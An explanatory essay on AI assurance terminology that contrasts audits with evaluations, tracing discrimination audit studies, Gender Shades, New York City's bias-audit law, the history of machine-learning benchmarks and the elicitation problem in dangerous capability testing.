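# Why frontier AI assurance speaks of evaluations rather than audits

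## What is the difference between an audit and an evaluation?

AI assurance is the work of giving people outside an AI company good reason to believe claims about its systems, such as that a chatbot will not help a stranger build a weapon or that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Researchers and lawmakers concerned with algorithmic discrimination called their checks audits. From 2022 on, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, and the bodies that test those models, spoke instead of evaluations ("evals"), red-teaming and testing. The activities can look much alike, since both involve feeding inputs to a system and recording the outputs. But people who hear that a system has passed an audit tend to assume more about who checked it, by what standard, and what would have happened if it had failed.

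Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Non-profit evaluators test those models from outside. One of them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has worked with developers to design and run tests. Governments began to set up safety institutes in 2023. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) have both tested advanced models before release. Researchers on algorithmic discrimination work mostly in universities, newsrooms and civil-society organisations, and study systems that rank job applicants, recognise faces or score defendants. "Third-party evaluator" is a common name for any assessor outside the developer, but it doesn't specify who pays the assessor, who grants access to the model or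 who may publish the results.

### The basic terms

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of frontier developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) carefully try to distinguish the terms. They want more audits, so they have some stake in defining the word strictly, but people who reject the proposal can still use the distinctions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Assessment covers work that involves either or both.

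An audit is a kind of assessment. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. The aim is to assure someone that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

"Evaluation" has a broad meaning here that includes the study of a company's management, whereas machine-learning researchers who say "eval" usually mean a scored test of a model. There are several kinds of these tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a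 model to show the most it can do. A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the capability.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. In *Assessing AI* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology distinguishes two kinds. Some red teams look for harms that nobody has foreseen, which calls for a broad mix of testers with few constraints. Others check whether a particular safeguard works, which calls for specialists and perhaps a strict protocol. Neither kind is an audit in itself. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists third-party auditing and red-teaming as separate mechanisms. It presents auditing as an alternative to companies assessing their own claims, and red-teaming as a way for developers to show that they attend to misuse.

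Assurance is an outsider's justified confidence, after a successful check, that a claim holds. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, used the word this way in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, where providing assurance means giving external stakeholders reliable evidence. A developer can therefore evaluate its model thoroughly and still provide no assurance, if nobody outside sees the results or has reason to trust them.

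### The definition from research on discrimination

Researchers on algorithmic discrimination define audits with a different emphasis. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), whose larger survey covers audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. The assessor must be independent of the team that built the system but may work for the same company. The target must be concrete, such as a deployed product or a widely used open-source model or dataset. A prototype that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, a rule of thumb that flags a hiring procedure when one group's selection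 rate is below 80% of another's. The assessment must also contribute to a consequential judgement about the system, which excludes papers that study fairness only in the abstract.

Some work counts as an audit under one definition but not the other. Suppose a journalist queries a public chatbot about job applicants with different names, compares the answers with the company's stated policy on bias, and publishes the result to force a correction. She has carried out an audit as Birhane and colleagues define it, even if she doesn't call it one; they included studies that never used the word. Her work is not what Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing, which requires a rigorous third party with deep access to non-public information. The fairness definition depends on the purpose of the work, while the frontier proposal puts more weight on the examiner's qualifications and access.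 Much of what METR or a safety institute calls evaluation could therefore count as auditing in the fairness researchers' sense, provided somebody states an expectation and uses the result to hold the developer to it.

### Four features of an audit

Two older audit professions are especially relevant and give a firmer basis for the distinction, since they have had longer to find out what goes wrong. Financial auditors examine a company's confidential records and judge whether its published accounts are credible. Auditors of management systems examine an organisation's procedures for controlling things such as quality or safety, often against standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces an ISO definition of an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and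 evaluating it objectively to determine how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. One can draw on both traditions to identify four features that distinguish an audit in the strong sense: an independent party, criteria fixed in advance, a conclusion addressed to outsiders, and consequences for both developer and auditor.

Independence is the most familiar of these and the hardest to pin down. The standard warning from finance is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm had a large client to keep and could audit work it had helped design. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the traditional rule to AI, that the auditor must have no conflict of interest with the audited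 company or department. The word "department" matters because ISO's definition also allows internal audits, in which an organisation examines itself. Labels for auditors also vary. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an external auditor is an independent party that the company hires, and a third-party auditor is one it does not hire. Birhane and colleagues call the hired auditor internal and reserve "external" for people with no contract with the target. So "an external auditor reviewed the model" can mean either that the developer hired the auditor or that the two had no contract. For assurance to the public, an independent party has to be someone outside the developer whose income and access do not depend on a favourable result, a test that real assessors meet to varying degrees.

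Criteria are the standards against which the assessor reaches a conclusion. They have to be set before the work starts, because an assessor who chooses the pass mark after seeing the score can pass anything. ISO's draft auditing guidelines (ISO, 2025) accordingly put defining each audit's objectives, scope and criteria before choosing its methods. Frontier AI has few agreed criteria, and NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records that public commenters on AI accountability disagreed about whether independent audits were possible without them. One alternative is to check a developer against its own promises, such as its frontier safety framework, the policy in which it links thresholds of capability to required safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and industry practice as well, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before release will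 pass verification easily.

An audit has to go beyond a score and reach a conclusion. Under ISO's draft *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), auditors generate findings, then determine conclusions, then prepare and distribute a report. An internal audit's conclusion can stop at the company's own management, while a financial audit's conclusion is for investors and the public to rely on. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, and Bogen describes how the auditor must conclude with "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Readers may still take more from such a verdict than the auditor intended. Financial auditors offer "reasonable assurance", a high but limited degree of confidence, while much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. Accountants call this difference the expectations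 gap.

An audit has consequences for both the audited organisation and the auditor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, says that an audit does not end with a thorough analysis of performance, because the organisation must face consequences or act on the outcome. Auditors, in turn, have their own work checked. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for the audits of listed companies, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors for misconduct. Its inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking, so this oversight does not guarantee good audits, but it does give auditors something to lose if they are careless.

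### One test, two uses

The difference is easiest to see when an audit and an evaluation use the same test. Suppose a model attempts forty hacking tasks in a closed computer environment and completes twelve. The developer has claimed that the model is below the level at which the developer's own policy requires extra safeguards.

| | The test alone, as an evaluation | The same test within an audit |
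|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The developer, a contractor or any outsider with access | An independent auditor, who runs the test or checks how the developer ran it |
| Question | How many of the tasks can the model complete? | Is the developer's claim about the model true? |
| Criteria | Optional; readers may decide later what counts as a worrying score | The auditor settles the threshold and the required elicitation before the run |
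| Other evidence | Usually the transcripts of the attempts | Records and interviews that show, for instance, that the tested version is the released one |
| Result | Twelve out of forty | The claim holds, holds with reservations, or fails |
| What follows | Whatever the developer or the reader decides | The developer must act on a failure, and the auditor answers for a careless conclusion |

A test can have every feature in the left-hand column and still be good. A developer's own staff may know the model better than any auditor and elicit more of its capabilities. But the score alone is not enough to determine whether twelve tasks is too many, or whether an outsider should believe the number.

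### Breadth and independence

Real assessments rarely fit neatly into one category, so Bogen places them on two scales instead of labelling them. One scale, scope of inquiry, has four levels, from broad to narrow. An exploratory assessment looks for harms without a fixed list, as when OpenAI told red-teamers testing GPT-4o to look for novel risks. A structured assessment works through a defined taxonomy of harms. A focused one uses several methods to study a single harm, such as a system's effect on elections. A specific one measures a single property against a defined metric or requirement.

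Bogen's other scale is degree of independence, which she rates as low, moderate or high depending on who decides which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public, and on whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same client. She discusses METR's work with developers under low independence, noting METR's own caution that nobody should mistake it for meaningful oversight. She rates the US safety institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as moderate because the parties did not disclose the details.

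Two audits of hiring software show how much projects called audits can differ. The auditing firm ORCAA examined a product of the company HireVue, which required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. The report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were presented. Academic researchers who audited a rival, pymetrics, published their contract, protocol and budget, took payment as a research grant before delivering results, and barred the company from editing the findings. Other scholars still accused them of a conflict of interest. Both projects checked a company's claims about bias, but a reader has far more reason to rely on the pymetrics findings.

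More independence is not always better. In a May 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) described a trade-off between credibility and access. People with no tie to a company can speak freely, but they often cannot see the technical details they need. She described the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools as having medium to high independence and very narrow scope. These audits produce figures that are comparable across companies, but they are poorly suited to finding discrimination that their metric does not capture. A developer's exploratory red-teaming before release, by contrast, has low independence and wide scope, and it can catch problems while there is still time to fix them.

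Neither scale matches the distinction between "audit" and "evaluation". A narrow test can stand alone or form part of an audit, and an outsider may evaluate a model without auditing anyone. Bogen's scheme directly covers criteria, the first of the four features, at the narrow end of the scope scale, where an assessor needs a defined metric or requirement. Consequences are on neither scale. Bogen treats a change in the company's behaviour as one of the goals an assessment may serve, and asks people to state the goal before they choose the method.

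### Why the words overlap

The terms are confused partly because auditing involves evaluating, and most definitions of auditing use the word "evaluation". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. NTIA lists audits as one type of evaluation, alongside risk assessments and pre-release certification, and says they should at least validate a developer's claims about performance, limitations and internal controls. Most AI audits therefore include evaluations, but most evaluations lack at least one of the defining features of an audit.

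People also use the two terms loosely, in both directions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work published as audits of AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. It counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, and concluded that the supposed audits looked more like evaluations. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their proposed levels of assurance. METR examined the company's written case for safety, which is closer to auditing financial accounts than to running a benchmark.

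The confusion causes problems mostly for people who write rules. Bogen imagines a room where everyone agrees that auditing is important, then finds out that some were thinking of frontier models and chip capacity, and others of the social effects of a classifier.

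## Why did research on algorithmic discrimination speak of audits?

Researchers who tested commercial algorithms for discrimination took the word "audit" from social science, where it had little to do with accounting. An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers, or people working for them, take part in an everyday process, such as renting a flat or applying for a job, to find out whether it treats people unequally. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to online platforms. It traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Teaching slides from Penn HCI date its origin a decade earlier, to the oversight that the British Parliament mandated for its anti-discrimination laws.

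### Testers and matched résumés

In some audit studies, researchers send testers, who may be hired actors or research assistants, to ask for a mortgage or apply for a job in person. Others are correspondence tests, which use letters or e-mails from fictitious people. In a typical one, researchers write two résumés with equal education and experience, put the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and randomly choose which version each employer gets. Because the choice is random, a gap in replies too large to be luck must come from the name. In-person tests can cover situations that letters can't, but any two testers differ in more than their race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it.

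Audit studies use deliberately simple statistics because their results often end up as evidence in lawsuits and policy debates. Researchers assign testers by coin toss and report percentages. Sandvig and colleagues describe the designs as "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them".

The method also breaks ordinary research ethics. Researchers don't ask participants for consent, because the study would fail if they knew about it. They waste the time of innocent employers and try to show that others are behaving immorally or even illegally. Scholars have accepted this because the evidence matters so much, but they don't accept it for less important questions. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants with a made-up story of food poisoning. His dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen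 restaurants sued. An auditor in this tradition therefore begins with a suspicion of serious wrongdoing and gives the target no notice, whereas a financial auditor works under contract with the company and expects to see its books.

### From landlords to platforms

Sandvig and colleagues open with the case of SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. American arranged the display so that its own flights came first, even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. In 1984 the regulator required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

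Disclosure seemed less promising for modern platforms. A search engine's code won't contain a line that singles out one race, and a harmful pattern may appear only when the algorithm processes particular data. The alternative was to vary the inputs and watch the outputs, as audit studies had done with landlords. Latanya Sweeney had already published such a study in 2013. According to Penn HCI, she found that a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than a white-sounding one to bring up a Google ad hinting at an arrest record.

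Sandvig and colleagues sketched five audit designs. Researchers could read the code, if somebody compelled the platform to disclose it. They could survey users about what they had seen, which leaves the platform undisturbed but relies on memory and makes it hard to infer a cause. They could scrape the site by sending it repeated automated queries and saving the answers. They could create "sock puppets", programs that pose as users and differ only in the characteristic under study. Or they could recruit large numbers of real people as testers. Sandvig and colleagues preferred this last design, partly for legal reasons. In 2014, they read the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as letting a website's operator decide what counted as authorised access, and a lawyer had told one of them that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

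Housing researchers used audits to measure how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. Audits of online platforms tend to single out one company because online markets are far more concentrated. Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries, so an audit of search engines is in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits would resemble investigative journalism or a prosecution and would have "an inherently oppositional character". They also admitted that they were stretching the word "audit", since several of their designs are not experiments.

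### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three services that classify a face in a photograph as male or female, sold to software developers by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to this because most of the people in them had light skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a collection released by the US government, so a service could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

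Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. These are the error rates from the tests, which they ran in April and May 2017:

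| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that quoted only the first column could make its product look ready for everyone. If the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, that alone could have produced the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru left open whether skin colour itself was the cause, since it may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training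 data.

Gender Shades calls its set of portraits a "benchmark", its method an "evaluation" that follows the practice of a US standards agency, and the whole exercise an "audit". Most machine-learning researchers would recognise the test as an evaluation. It was also an audit in the sense Birhane and colleagues later gave the word, because it tested three named products on sale against the expectation that they should work about equally well for everybody. Not all the auditors were outsiders, as Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

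Publicity was the only sanction available, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) measured its effect. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. When Raji and Buolamwini reran the benchmark in August 2018, error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker women and Kairos's 22.50%. Amazon's error rate for this group in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Face++ the year before.

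This is fairly good evidence that naming companies made a difference, since the two that had not been named still had the problem. But it covers only five companies, and the three that were named were not chosen at random. The portraits could also be downloaded, so those three could have improved more on parliamentarians than on faces in general.

### Audits from the inside

Outside auditors usually arrive after a product has done harm, and they see only its outputs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a paper with mostly Google authors, proposed that a company's own staff should audit its systems before launch. It quotes a software engineering standard that defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards or plans, and it looks to older industries for auditing methods.

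They took failure modes and effects analysis from aerospace, where engineers list the ways a design could fail and try to remove them before anyone gets hurt. Makers of medical devices in the United States have to keep a design history file, a record of every stage of development, and must follow controls that depend on the device's intended use, with far fewer for a tongue depressor than for a deep brain implant. They took the idea of internal auditors with free access to people and records across the organisation from finance, along with a warning about falling behind the technology. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". Pressure to examine the systems themselves grew only after a corporate scandal and a new law in the 1970s.

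Raji and colleagues combined these into a procedure with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate the stages before testing with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. During scoping, the auditors ask who could suffer if the system worked badly. During mapping, they interview the engineers and list possible failures. A false alarm from the screening tool may break up a family, and a missed case may leave a child in danger. The smile detector may exclude people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The auditors then look for the documents that the project should have produced, and sometimes find that nobody wrote them.

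Unlike an outside test of a finished product, an internal audit can stop a product before it hurts anyone. But the auditors are employees, and without agreed standards they measure the product against the company's own AI principles, which critics have called vague. Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because the audits leave documents that outsiders could later examine. By 2020, "audit" could mean an uninvited test by critics or a cooperative review by a company's own employees.

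### Why the word fitted

The name suited this field anyway, largely because the law already prohibited discrimination. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that US federal statutes on race, sex, age and disability cover automated employment decisions in every state, even without a law specific to AI. An employer may be liable for disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, or for disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient business reason. An auditor of hiring software could therefore start from a standard that the company was already bound to meet, without first having to persuade anyone that discrimination was harmful.

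The standard was never complete. Buolamwini and Gebru had no legal limit on error rates to apply to a face classifier, and Sandvig and colleagues wanted audits to reach conduct that was harmful but lawful. Governments also disagree about disparate impact. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to deprioritise enforcing it, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, while New York State wrote it expressly into its human rights law that December. Illinois has gone further on AI. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that, since January 2026, an employer there commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent.

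The term "audit" also suited this research because its targets were usually products already in use. A face classifier on sale has customers and a known purpose, so an auditor can say who is harmed by its mistakes and how it should treat those people. Even in the internal audits Raji and colleagues describe, which take place before launch, auditors begin by writing down the intended use.

Outside auditors often needed no permission. Buolamwini and Gebru used services that the companies had already opened to the public, so no contract let the companies choose the questions or edit the findings. Outside auditors could publish freely but could rarely find out why a system failed, which is the trade-off between credibility and access that Bogen described.

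### New York City's bias audits

New York City made bias audits a legal duty when its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits for commercial algorithmic systems. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from the company Bias Audit USA.

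The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool screens 100 men and 100 women and passes 40 of the men and 28 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.7.

- Selection rate for men: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- Selection rate for women: 28 / 100 = 0.28
- Impact ratio for women: 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

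This tool would have had to pass 32 women to reach the 0.80 ratio in the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so once the auditor reports 0.70 and the employer posts it, both have complied with the law. According to the National Law Review, the city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the result.

An audit's result can depend as much on the choice of data as on the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law lets an audit leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the choice is disclosed. Suppose the tool passed 25 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in the first half of the year, and 15 of 50 men and 18 of 50 women in the second half. The totals are the same 40 men and 28 women. An audit of the second half alone would find that women passed at a higher rate than men, 0.36 against 0.30, and would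 give women a ratio of 1.00. The rules also let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

An impact ratio is also weaker evidence of discrimination than an audit study. Researchers who send out matched résumés know that Emily and Lakisha are equally qualified, because they wrote both résumés. The ratio compares real applicants, who may differ in many ways. A ratio of 0.70 might reflect a biased tool or a difference in experience between the men and women who applied, and a ratio of 1.00 could hide discrimination if the women were better qualified. Some auditors have concerns about the law too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits carried out under the law while building software to automate them for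 the firm Eticas.ai. They list the law's data requirements, its demographic coverage and the impact ratio among the points other cities should consider before copying the law.

The law requires an independent auditor and a public result, but it lacks two other features of an audit in the strong sense: a criterion for passing and a consequence for doing badly. The term "bias audit" suggests to a job applicant that somebody has checked the tool and found it fair, but the law guarantees only that somebody has calculated the ratios.

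Few employers have published even that. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 transparency notices (3.3%). These figures aren't compliance rates, because outsiders don't know how many of the 391 were using a tool that the law covers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to the NYSSCPA, the state's society of accountants. Applicants can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law or has decided that it doesn't apply. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concluded in *New Research*, its account of the findings, that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

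The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, didn't do much better. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which also mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. By Langley's account, the department had found one problem among 32 companies where the state's auditors found at least 17. That count comes second-hand from a seller of bias audits, so it needs some caution. The Comptroller's review is closer to an audit in the strong sense than most of what Local Law 144 requires, since an outside body compared the agency's work with its legal duties, reached a verdict and got a response. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko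 and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, though that forecast was about the agency's work as a whole.

For now an employer with a poor ratio probably has more to fear from ordinary discrimination law. The National Law Review warns that New York State's amendment raises the risk of using a hiring tool when the data show a disparate impact, or of using one without checking for one. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants useful evidence against it, but it can avoid publishing any ratio by deciding that the city's law doesn't cover its software.

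## What did "evaluation" mean in machine learning before frontier safety testing?

Machine-learning researchers evaluated a system mainly to find out whether it worked better than other systems. They took the word "benchmark" from people who bought computers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the Auerbach Corporation's reports of 1962 compared computers by their performance on the same sample tasks. By 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of test programs to choose between vendors. *More than Marketing?* (2024) adds that public agencies had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private firms could settle for something cheaper. Researchers later used the method to compare algorithms that nobody was planning to buy, and they usually published the results in a paper.

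### The common task method

Older researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of how research on language technology has changed, remember a time before metrics. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave them "patient money" without asking for deliverables. They showed their work in small demonstrations, which impressed colleagues if no machine had done such a thing before.

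This left researchers open to the charge that they were being fooled by glamorous theories. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA promoted an alternative, later called the common task framework. An organiser publishes training data with the correct answers attached and holds back more data for a test. Research groups then build systems to do the same task. A referee scores every system on the held-back data, using an agreed metric, and ranks the results. Since the competitors haven't seen the test data, a system can't score well just by memorising it.

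DARPA's speech recognition programme used common data from the start, according to Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development*. One collection, TIMIT, had recordings of many speakers for basic research. Another, Resource Management, had fewer speakers and represented an application that interested DARPA. Research groups were to run their systems on 100 test sentences before a meeting in March 1987 and bring the results.

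The usual metric for speech recognition is the word error rate. *ASR Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards agency that would later house the American safety institute, defines it as the number of words a system inserted, left out or got wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a caller says "show me flights from Boston to Denver" and the system writes "show me the flights from Austin to Denver", it has inserted one word and got one wrong. The correct transcript has seven words, so the error rate is 2/7, or about 29%. In one NIST collection, captions that people had written for broadcasts had an error rate of 10.3%, a figure that can be used to compare a machine with human captioners.

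The method let groups that had updated their results twice a year test an idea every hour, keep whatever raised the score and try again, a process researchers call hill climbing. It also made comparison possible in some fields. Few developers of face recognition had reported results on the same photographs before 1993, when the US government began a programme called FERET to test the technology. The programme cost more than $6.5 million over five years, partly because its sponsor, the Department of Defense, wanted to draw researchers to the problem.

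Scores also came to matter for funding. One researcher in the interview study credited this to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". A group could therefore lose its grant over a poor result, but nobody had to withdraw a product, because there usually wasn't one. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) points out that a language benchmark tests an algorithm built for that benchmark, whereas benchmarks elsewhere in computing test a full system with some other main purpose. The auditors of face classifiers and hiring tools, by contrast, started from products that people already used.

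Commercial interests did cause some unease. In slides for a workshop on evaluating language technology, Geoffrois (2004) considered whether organisers should publish results under participants' names. He called this the only scientifically acceptable option, but worried about the commercial stakes and about people misunderstanding scores out of context.

### From ImageNet to "evals"

ImageNet took the method to a much larger scale. The classification task that made it famous uses over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a falling error rate as progress at that task. An annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and some researchers outside computer vision cited improvements on ImageNet as evidence of progress towards general-purpose AI.

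In language research, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) has had a similar role since 2018. A system attempts a set of English tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether one follows from the other, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, added tasks such as question answering. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

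Large language models could attempt many tasks without separate training for each, so researchers wanted broader collections of tasks and common software for running them. BIG-bench and Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) provided such collections. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, released a program called an evaluation harness that runs many benchmarks on a model in the same way.

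When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also released software called OpenAI Evals. *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, describes the software as a framework for creating and running benchmarks, which OpenAI used to find shortcomings in its models and to check that new versions had not got worse. The software's documentation defines an "eval" as "a task used to evaluate the quality of a system's behavior". OpenAI invited anyone to submit an eval and said that its staff reviewed submissions when considering improvements to upcoming models. An eval could be as small as OpenAI's example, a set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong. Some templates had a model grade the answers. Researchers already said "eval" among themselves, but the software probably helped to make it an everyday noun.

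By this time, people who built models took it for granted that they would run the tests themselves and understand a score mainly by comparing it with other scores. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Developers also assumed that a better score was good news and that their readers would be other researchers or engineers who knew how the test worked.

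The common task method originally gave developers less control. Groups often ran their own systems, but a referee supplied the test data and scoring rules. There is no such referee when a company chooses the tests, runs them and announces the results itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts, found that evaluations of general-purpose models seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than public or regulatory interests.

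### What a score means

Suppose a model attempts 200 test items and answers 124 correctly. Its score is 62%, and a standard formula shows how much that figure might owe to the luck of the draw:

- Score: 124 / 200 = 0.62
- Standard error: √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034
- 95% interval: 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about 0.55 to 0.69

The calculation treats the 200 items as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the whole pool. More items give a narrower interval. A model that answered 496 of 800 items correctly would also score 62%, but with an interval of about 59% to 65%.

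Researchers need this kind of precision to rank models. If another model scored 68% on its own sample of 200 items, chance could easily explain the six-point gap, so it would be too early to say which model is better. But adding items will not show whether 62% is acceptable, because that depends on what happens after a mistake. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who compared two well-known classification tasks. Accuracy of 80% might be enough for botanists sorting irises, but someone who intends to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

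An auditor would have to get that standard from somewhere else. With a pass mark of 50%, the model with 124 correct answers would pass fairly clearly. At 60%, it would pass on its raw score, but the interval would include failing scores, so the auditor would also need a rule for doubtful cases.

### When a high score is bad news

The first dangerous capability evaluations used much the same techniques as benchmarks, but a higher score now indicated greater risk. If the 200 items test whether a model can carry out steps in a cyberattack, a developer hoping to release the model would rather see 20% than 62%.

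A low score may reflect only weak elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement reports that, before the training that turned it into an assistant, the model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions" in an exam. The later training did not improve its exam performance, which seemed to come mostly from what it had already learned. A less careful tester could therefore have mistaken the earlier model's failure to respond to the format for a lack of knowledge.

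Suppose a second team gives the cyberattack model better instructions and some software tools, and it now completes 150 of the 200 items, or 75%. This is outside the first team's interval of 55% to 69%, even though the first team did its arithmetic correctly. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for the testers' effort and skill, which no formula based on one team's score can capture.

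Competition partly solves this problem on ordinary benchmarks, because every developer wants its own model to score as high as possible. But if a high score could delay a release, a developer that runs its own test has a reason to stop early. It can do so without cheating, by trying only the obvious prompts and reporting the results.

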